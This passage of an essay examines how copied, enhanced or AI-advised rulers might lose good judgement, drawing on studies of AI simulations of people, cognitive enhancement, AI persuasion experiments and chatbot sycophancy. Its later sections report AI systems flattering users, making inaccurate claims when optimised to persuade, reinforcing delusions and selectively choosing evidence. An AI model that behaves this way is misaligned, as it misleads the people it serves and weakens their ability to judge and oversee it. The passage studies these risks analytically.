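Copying might also limit the value drift that Ngo expected over a billion years of thought. A commenter on his 2019 list pointed out that nobody has to think that long without a break. A trusted mind could store a copy of itself, run for 30 days and then hand control to the stored copy, which would do the same. A group of people could do this too. The commenter offered this as a quibble, and agreed that even the wisest group would probably choose badly in some situations if it had absolute power.

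The scheme would greatly reduce drift. With monthly restarts, 4,000 years of thought would consist of about 48,700 shifts. If the yearly chance of losing some important value were one in 1,000, hardly anyone would still hold it after 4,000 unbroken years. With restarts, it would be lost in only about four of the shifts, and each time the next shift would begin with the value intact.

Four bad shifts could still do permanent damage, particularly if one of them altered the stored copy. Restarting also doesn't help with anything that goes wrong quickly, and the students in the Swiss experiment on power became more selfish within a single session. Any fault in the original person would return every month, as would the moral mistakes of the original's time, so a slaveholder who restarted monthly would never come to hate slavery.

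Memory is another difficulty. A mind that forgets everything each month can't learn from its mistakes unless it leaves notes for the next version, but those notes can also pass on a changed outlook. After a century, a new version would have only 30 days to catch up on everything that had happened, and would depend on whoever wrote the summary.

Florence tried something similar with ordinary people. Its chief magistrates served only two months, and officials drew their names from bags, so that no one could hold power for long. The Medici family dominated the city for most of the 60 years after 1434, partly by controlling which names went into the bags. Someone who controlled the stored copy or the notes would have the same advantage.

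### AI models of particular people

Nobody can store a whole person yet, but researchers and companies already build AI models that imitate individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then asked a language model to answer survey questions as each person would. An early version of the study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the models were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later, not that the models gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time.

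The current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Given only someone's demographic details, the model matched 60.4 per cent of their answers, barely better than always choosing the most popular answer. Given both the interview and other survey answers, it matched 72.8 per cent, while people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

The models were much worse at predicting what people would do with money. In five economic games with real stakes, participants made choices such as how much to share with a stranger. None of the prompted models predicted these choices better than assuming everyone would act like the average participant. How people share is closer to what matters in a ruler or an official than how they answer a survey, so a model that reproduces someone's opinions may be a poor guide to how that person would use power.

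Results on unfamiliar questions are also weaker. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built models of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then tested both the people and their models in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their model was only 0.20, and it was lower on political subjects. The models' answers were closer to those the underlying language model gave without information about anyone than to the answers of the people they imitated. Most of the results came from GPT-4.1, but newer language models did no better overall.

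Park and colleagues found the opposite. Their best simulations agreed more with the individual than with a generic simulation. The two teams used different models, personal information and questions, so both may be right about what they tested. Neither study shows that a model would keep resembling someone over years of new experience.

Shared errors limit what a government could learn by consulting models of its citizens. Peng and colleagues calculated that the average answer from their models was about as accurate as the average from a random sample of ten people. A ministry that polled a million models might learn little more than it would from ten people, because it would largely be asking the same language model a million times. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) sensibly treats models' answers as predictions to compare with human answers.

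Politicians mostly use cruder imitations. In 2024 Steve Endacott, the chairman of Neural Voice, stood for the British Parliament with an AI version of himself, as Lib Dem Voice's *AI Chatbots should not play a role in our parliamentary democracy* recounts. The following year Neural Voice built one for the Labour MP Mark Sewards. The company used recordings from Parliament, his social media profiles and his earlier correspondence with constituents, according to N1's Croatian news report *Bez birokracije i čekanja*. PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* noted that the chatbot had strict limits and would not replace his staff's casework.

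Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an avatar that answered voters' questions around the clock. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, says in a conversation on archive.tw that callers could also use it to update his platform. Anno won about 2.3 per cent of the vote and entered Japan's upper house a year later.

American campaigns are using similar technology on a larger scale before the November 2026 elections. One Democratic firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent more than three million messages this cycle and held over 35,000 individual conversations. Campaigns usually supply the material these systems draw on, and some systems discuss only that material. They copy a candidate's stated positions and sometimes the candidate's manner, but not the judgement the candidate would bring to a new problem.

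Even so, a candidate who can hold thousands of conversations at once could make thousands of slightly different promises. Politicians have always told different audiences what they wanted to hear, and journalists have caught them by comparing speeches. Private text messages are harder to compare, and most American states do not require campaigns to tell voters they are talking to an AI. Businesses have long had to answer for promises their authorised agents make, and a similar rule could cover candidates without anyone having to decide whether the AI is really a copy of them.

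## People whose intelligence is enhanced

Unlike copying an official, enhancing people's intelligence would give them abilities they never had. This might improve their judgement, but making people better at reaching their goals need not improve the goals, so enhancing a tyrant might only produce a more effective tyrant. Enhancement might also change what people want without anyone intending it.

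People might become more capable through biological changes such as drugs or genetic selection, through brain implants, or through constant help from AI. A person can stop taking a drug or switch off an implant, but a genetic change lasts for life. Help from AI doesn't change the brain, at least at first, and the supplier can withdraw that help at any time.

### What drugs, genes and implants can do now

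No existing biological method raises intelligence much. For *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults three supposed "smart drugs", including modafinil, and a placebo in separate sessions. The participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that fitted within a weight limit. On the drugs they spent longer and tried more combinations, but their choices were less careful and their results slightly worse. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues calculated that picking the embryo with the highest genetic score for IQ out of ten would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. The child would also need decades to reach high office.

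Brain implants can help people who have lost the ability to speak or move. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text. It got 97.5 per cent of words right, from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute, while most people talk at around 150. The company Neuralink, whose implant lets paralysed people control a computer, said in January 2026 that 21 people were taking part in its trials.

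There is less evidence that implants can improve thinking. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) studied 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains and stimulated an area involved in memory whenever a patient seemed likely to forget a word. This improved recall by about 15 per cent. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. A faster connection to a computer might not do so. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that people think and act at only about ten bits per second, far more slowly than their senses take in information.

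### Whether more intelligent people judge better

Nobody can yet enhance people's intelligence enough to see how they would behave, so the best evidence comes from natural differences in intelligence. More intelligent people avoid many mistakes. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that people who do well on tests of rationality also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, recall that almost every bias in their early research was related to intelligence.

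The exception is *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) concluded that the strength of this bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one of Stanovich and West's experiments, some university students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban its sale. Other students read the same thing about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent students were just as biased as the rest.

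Intelligence does help when researchers tell people to set their opinions aside, as in logic tests with obviously false premises. Judges receive similar instructions, but heads of government usually don't. Most of these studies used students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, so researchers could have missed a modest effect.

A well-known experiment suggested that ability might even make the bias worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results. In one version, 223 of the 298 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 107 of the 128 who didn't. Patients recovered less often with the cream (75 per cent) than without it (84 per cent), but the cream looks successful because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other participants were shown the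 same numbers, presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. In each group, the researchers swapped the labels for some people, which reversed the right answer.

When the table was about skin cream, people with better numerical skills did better whatever their politics. When it was about guns, those skills helped mainly if the right answer suited the person's politics. Among highly numerate people, those who would welcome the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who wouldn't, compared with 25 points among less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people bother to check an obvious answer only when they dislike it. An enhanced politician who reasoned this way would get better at defending existing opinions but not at correcting them.

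But the difference between the two gaps was uncertain, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, and later studies have mostly failed to find it. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran a similar test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People were about nine points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numerical skill helped just as much when the answer didn't suit them. On gun control, the political gap was larger among the less numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan had suggested that earlier attempts failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative, so Stagnaro and colleagues checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that their own sample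 was good enough.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* that people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no less biased towards their own side. A leader with enhanced intelligence might therefore make fewer mistakes but still favour the same people.

Intelligence may also help people cooperate. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. The higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally at first, but cooperation then rose almost to its maximum in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the others. When the researchers made each series of games more likely to end early, players had less to gain from future cooperation, and the difference disappeared.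 The more intelligent players had apparently learned when cooperation would benefit them. This is encouraging about politicians who must deal with the same colleagues for years, but much less so about a ruler who has a machine army and doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

Ian Deary and colleagues (2008) followed 7,070 British people born in 1970 and found that those who had scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten were less racist and more supportive of working women at 30. Education explained part of this, and intelligent people raised in another society might learn different attitudes equally well. In 1945 the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. All scored above average, and Hermann Göring scored 138. The scores suggest that intelligence doesn't reliably prevent cruelty, but not that it makes people cruel, since incompetent people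 rarely run governments.

### Treatments that change what people want

Doctors have already seen a treatment change patients' motives by accident. Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, which helps to control movement and affects how people respond to rewards. Drugs called dopamine agonists mimic dopamine and ease patients' movement problems, but some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

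NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* describes a study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, supported by a drug manufacturer. MDedge reported that 17 per cent of patients taking dopamine agonists had at least one impulse control disorder at the time of the study, compared with 7 per cent of the others. More patients have one at some point. Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed patients for up to five years in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson’s patients taking dopamine agonists*, 51.5 per cent of those who had ever taken the drugs developed a disorder, compared with 12.4 per cent of those who never had.

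Most patients in these comparison groups were taking other medicines, so the groups don't show what the disease does by itself. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not started treatment with 143 healthy people. The patients were no more likely than the healthy people to report impulse control symptoms. About a fifth of each group reported at least one on a questionnaire, which picks up milder problems than an interview does.

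Some patients seem to be more vulnerable than others. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, patients with impulse control disorders were more likely to have been impulsive before they became ill. But personality alone is unlikely to explain the disorders, because Corvol and colleagues found that the risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs.

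The drugs can therefore make people want things they did not want before, without making them confused or unable to plan. This doesn't show that enhancing intelligence would do the same, because the drugs treat an illness and do not make anyone cleverer. Compulsive gambling is also very different from ceasing to care about human rights. More generally, though, brain systems do several jobs, so a treatment aimed at one job may affect another.

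The person may also need someone else to notice the change. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* cites evidence that patients tend to underreport these problems and that few mention them unless a doctor asks. A patient's husband or wife can call the doctor, who can reduce the dose. A president's staff would find it harder to report that the president had changed, particularly if the same treatment had made him or her more productive.

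A person can knowingly accept changes to their mind in exchange for an implant's benefits. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain implant greatly improved his movement but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. With the implant off, he was rational but could not leave his bed. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he decided to keep it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Since he agreed beforehand, his altered wishes don't count as value drift. Few people would want a head of state to make the same choice without consulting anyone.

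### Help from AI and the loss of skill

People who use AI constantly may become less capable without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible case in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without it in the three months after.

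The study was not a randomised trial, and other things had changed. The doctors carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, so they may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before it was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case loss of skill explains only part of the drop.

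Experiments give clearer evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without it, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who could use AI saved hardly any time and scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Those who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it do the work.

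Over-reliance can also harm people who already have the skill. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, although all the doctors had had 20 hours of training in how to use AI. The experiment was small, with 44 doctors, but it tested whether people notice when their adviser is wrong, which is the ability an AI-assisted ruler would most need.

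So a person with AI help may be very capable overall but become less able to judge that help. They might also come to rely on the AI to decide what they want, which would be especially dangerous if it flattered or misled them. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether that happens.

### Whether morality needs enhancing too

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008, and later in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous unless people also became morally better. They point out that it is usually easier to do great harm than great good. One person with a bomb can kill hundreds, but rarely has a chance to save as many. As knowledge spreads, more people gain the means to do terrible damage, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up. Human moral feelings, which evolved in small groups, make people care more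 about relatives and neighbours than about distant strangers or future generations. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair, alongside moral education.

Some arithmetic helps explain their alarm. If *N* people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

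$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If *p* is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 such people and 63 per cent with a million. A moral enhancement that made all million people half as dangerous would reduce the risk only to 39 per cent. To bring it back to 0.1 per cent, the treatment would have to make each person about 1,000 times less dangerous. The people who most needed it would also be the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu suggested that safe moral enhancements, if anyone developed them, should be compulsory, but that would give great power to whoever decided what counted as moral.

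John Harris, a British bioethicist, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that doing right is a virtue only if people are able to do wrong. He quoted Milton's God, who made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris also thought that much immorality rests on false beliefs, such as a racist's beliefs about other races, which better reasoning and education can correct. On this view, cognitive enhancement is a form of moral enhancement. It would also help people invent vaccines and other defences against disasters. Persson and Savulescu answered that naturally kind people are no less free than others, so a treatment that made someone equally kind need not take away their freedom.

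Harris's claim about false beliefs has some support, since more intelligent people are better at telling truth from falsehood. But a racist may keep his false beliefs because they suit him, and it is much less clear that intelligence helps with that. The problem for Persson and Savulescu is that nobody has a reliable moral enhancement to offer. A well-known 2005 experiment suggested that the hormone oxytocin made people more willing to trust strangers with money, but Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) found no overall effect when they repeated it on a larger scale. Even if oxytocin did increase trust, that would be a doubtful improvement, since trust also helps swindlers.

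### A worry about AI, or about progress?

In his 2018 exchange with Wei Dai, Rohin Shah said that all of Dai's worries would apply equally to a technology that made people smarter. Dai replied that smarter people would probably make faster progress in everything, including philosophy and ethics, whereas he feared that with AI, technology might advance faster than those other fields, as in his example about nuclear weapons. Shah agreed, and explained that he had meant the problems come from progress in general and AI only makes them worse. He took this as a weak reason to expect solutions from outside AI, but Dai didn't see why it was a reason.

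Shah's remark counts against the idea that only AI could cause these problems. A drug that doubled everyone's intelligence might also lead to new weapons before anyone had agreed how to control them. The remark is weaker evidence about solutions, because dangers with the same cause can still need different safeguards.

Dai's reply may be too hopeful about smarter people. Greater intelligence might speed up engineering more than ethics, because an engineer soon finds out whether a weapon works, while a philosopher can be wrong for a lifetime without any experiment showing it. People who rely on AI could face the same imbalance, because it is easier to train a system on problems whose answers someone can check. The worry would apply in principle to other forms of enhancement, but AI is the only one now improving quickly, so for now the worry is mostly about AI.

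The four questions have different answers for different dangers. A very intelligent ruler with bad goals would be a familiar problem, even if the enhancement were new. Courts, journalists and rivals could still restrain that ruler if they had similar abilities, so one remedy is to make enhancement widely available. If only the ruler had it, and the advantage were large, the others might not be able to work out what the ruler was doing, which would leave an old failure without its remedy. Someone far more intelligent than any human so far would also be outside the range of every study of intelligence and bias, so nobody knows whether the findings would still apply.

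If a treatment altered a ruler's motives, that would be an old kind of failure, since alcohol and illness have impaired leaders for centuries. The remedy is for somebody else to notice and stop the treatment. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the US vice president and a majority of the cabinet can suspend a president's powers, but if the president objects, keeping them suspended takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. That vote would be very hard to win against a president who seemed sharper than ever.

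Losing skills to AI is mostly an old problem on a larger scale. Airlines have worried for decades that pilots who rely on autopilots forget how to fly, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Doctors and officials could practise without AI in the same way, as long as their employers accepted that they would get less done while practising.

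## People facing superhuman persuasion

A ruler who refused every drug and implant could still be persuaded by someone who argued better than any human. Sped-up, copied or greatly enhanced people do not yet exist, but hundreds of millions of people talk to AI systems every week, and researchers have measured how persuasive those systems are.

AI persuasion is *superhuman* if it works better than the best human persuasion. That is a much lower standard than being irresistible. If the best salesperson in the world sells to one customer in ten, an AI that sells to one in eight is superhuman, even though seven in eight customers still don't buy.

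The danger also depends on whom the AI persuades. Someone who wants to win an election needs a small effect on many people and can ignore those who don't respond, whereas someone who wants to control a powerful AI system through its principal needs a large effect on one person but can spend years trying. Most of the experiments measure effects on the public, so we have to guess how far the results apply to principals.

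### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

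The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers and the 87 most persuasive of the 1,154 people who entered an online tournament.

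| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters still lost to the AI after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the researchers' main estimates, none of the 275 people who tried to persuade participants in the first two experiments did as well as the average AI conversation. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

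In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their human partners were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for the canvassers.

By this standard, AI is already superhuman at changing strangers' minds in writing. It may not be better than a friend, a family doctor or a good politician speaking in person. The experiments also didn't let people paste in prepared text, which professionals might do in real life.

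### Why the AI won

The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage probably came from saying more, rather than from special insight into people. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted success very well.

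The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. The share of false claims participants heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, found the same pattern. It had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models, and randomly varied the models' tactics. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Psychologically subtler tactics, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive.

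But the models became less accurate as they made more factual claims. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims when told to supply facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with every persuasive advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

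Arguing for the truth may not give an AI much advantage either. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version without safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects. The truth did have some advantage in producing large changes in belief, since 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 8 per cent when it argued for it.

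The psychologist Tom Stafford is more hopeful. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that people will trust AI models less if the models start telling them invented facts. That may be right over several years, once people have found out. But the conspiracy experiments suggest the opposite in the short term. People trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy theory, and the increase was larger than after it had argued against one.

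### What might be new about an AI persuader

People have always used true and false arguments to change one another's minds. AI might do something new by tailoring arguments to each person, never getting tired, talking to everyone at once, or searching for whatever persuades, whether or not it is true. Experiments have tested some of these possibilities much more than others.

| Possible advantage | Did these experiments isolate it? | What they found |
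|---|---|---|
| Speed and volume | Yes | Without it, AI only equalled coached debaters |
| Tailoring to the individual | Yes | It added about 0.4 points on average |
| Searching for replies that work | Partly | It added 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Patience over months or years | No | Conversations had ten exchanges at most |
| Talking to everyone at once | No | Results describe the effect per conversation |

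The result for tailoring is surprising, given how much people worry about it. But the models had only a few details about each person, such as age, party and the reasons they gave for their opinion. An AI that had read a president's messages for five years would have far more information about that president.

To test searching among possible replies, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The first model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, although no one had instructed them to be less accurate.

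Considering more possible replies would probably bring the AI diminishing returns. If the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical reply, and the best of a million 4.9. The AI would have to consider more than 80,000 times as many replies to triple its gain. It would also need to predict people's reactions almost perfectly, or it would choose replies whose effect it had overestimated.

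Dai worries about what happens outside the bell curve. Adversarial examples that fool image classifiers are far more confusing to them than ordinary photographs. If a few very unusual arguments had a similar effect on people, testing 12 sensible replies would never reveal them. Finding them would probably require trying strange arguments on many people, which a company with hundreds of millions of users could do. These experiments found no such argument, but they didn't include the kind of search that might find one.

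### Why political persuasion usually fails

Anyone who has worked on a political campaign may find these results hard to believe. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. By election day, voters have heard most of the arguments they care about, and most voters can simply follow their party.

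The exceptions help explain the difference. Campaigns did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. They could also persuade people months before a general election, but the effect wore off before anyone voted. The British experiments were more like these easier cases, because participants heard one side of a policy question and answered immediately.

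The effects of AI persuasion wear off too. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. So a single conversation has little lasting effect, though the effect may not have time to fade in people who talk to the same AI every day.

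Hause Lin and colleagues tested a harder case about two months before the 2024 American election. An AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), a comment in *Nature*, raises the concern that chatbots' facts are not always accurate, especially when the chatbots support right-wing positions.

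The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has made the broadest case that people are hard to fool. His paper *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) argues that natural selection would have worked against people who believed whatever they heard, because others would have exploited them. On this view, we check claims against what we already know, judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the arguments. Mercier thinks this makes us too stubborn more often than too credulous and explains why so much propaganda fails.

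History partly supports him. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that Nazi radio propaganda worked best where people had long been antisemitic, and backfired where they had not. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church, or "Moonies", when newspapers were accusing it of brainwashing. About nine in ten never joined, and most who did left within a few years.

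But propaganda can work if it starts early and has no competition. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic half a century later than Germans born before or after them. Jim Jones, the leader of the Peoples Temple, moved his followers to a remote settlement in Guyana, where more than 900 people died in 1978. He also used armed guards, so the case is poor evidence of what persuasion can do alone and better evidence of what can happen when people are cut off from other views.

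Mercier's theory also leaves room for AI to persuade people. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* he says people will accept a message that contradicts their beliefs if they trust its source or it comes with good arguments. AI can supply arguments faster than anyone can check them, and it can earn trust by being right about tax forms and train times for years. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's work similarly objects that the failure of mass propaganda is weak evidence of how well one person can deceive another. Mercier once gave 20 euros to a man who pretended to be a doctor in a hurry. Conversations with AI are more like that encounter than like a radio broadcast, because they are one-on-one.

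### AI that agrees with its user

AI models may mislead principals even when no enemy is involved. They often give users the answers they want to hear, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. This can happen because companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had become excessively flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

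*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how flattery from an AI affects people's judgement. In one, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI that either took their side or did not. Those with the flattering AI became surer that they had been right and less willing to make peace. In the other, participants only imagined the quarrel, and the effect of flattery was about twice as large on how right they felt and about three times as large on their willingness to make peace. Participants also liked the flattering AI better and were more willing to use it again, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to leave some flattery in.

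AI can also flatter without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers while an AI gave them examples. Even an ordinary GPT model with no instruction to flatter made participants more confident over three rounds, because agreeable AI tends to choose examples that fit the user's guess. Participants who were given random examples of the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guesses.

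Bayes' rule shows why this can mislead even a careful thinker. If *h* is a belief and *d* is new evidence, then

$$\frac{P(h \mid d)}{P(\text{not } h \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid h)}{P(d \mid \text{not } h)} \times \frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)}$$

Evidence multiplies the odds that a belief is true by how much more likely that evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a president thinks there is an even chance that a rival country will back down in a crisis, and an encouraging intelligence report is twice as likely if the rival will back down as if it won't. After five independent encouraging reports, the odds are 32 to one, so he should be 97 per cent sure that it will.

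Now suppose an AI assistant read a thousand reports and picked the five he would most enjoy. It could have found five encouraging reports whether or not the rival was going to back down, so they are almost no evidence either way. Every report is genuine, but if he doesn't realise how the AI chose them, he will still be 97 per cent sure.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of whole conversations. The user states an opinion, the chatbot supports it, the user becomes more confident and states it more strongly, and the cycle repeats. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made these spirals less common in the model but did not eliminate them.

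A flattered principal may also stop wanting to talk to people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared AI that supported users' views with AI that stayed neutral, and found that the supportive AI had this effect over time. A ruler affected this way would find ministers who disagree with him even more tiresome.

### Chatbots and delusions

Some people have come to believe extraordinary things. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, spent three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory he thought could break the world's encryption. The New York Times reported that he had no history of mental illness, and that he asked the chatbot dozens of times whether he was deluded, but it kept reassuring him. He finally asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him the story was almost certainly untrue.

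The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 such cases by the time of the spiralling study. The study also mentions at least 14 linked deaths and five lawsuits over deaths. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 real-world reports. These figures cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some of them would develop psychosis in any year regardless of chatbots, and someone already becoming ill might turn to one. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because most of the evidence comes from news stories and individual case reports, and nobody has yet established the cause.

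The chatbot's design seems to matter. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants assessed how different models handled users with delusional ideas. One noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". Another found that GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses. These are individual observations, but they suggest that developers can reduce the problem.

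Most heads of government are less vulnerable to AI persuasion than a lonely person who talks to a chatbot all night, because other people keep interrupting them. A ruler with an automated army would depend less on other people and could prevent these interruptions.

### Courtiers and yes-men

Flattery of rulers long predates chatbots, and Machiavelli devoted a chapter of *The Prince* to avoiding it. He advised a ruler to let only a few wise people he had chosen speak freely, and only when asked, because a prince who lets everyone tell him the truth soon loses respect.

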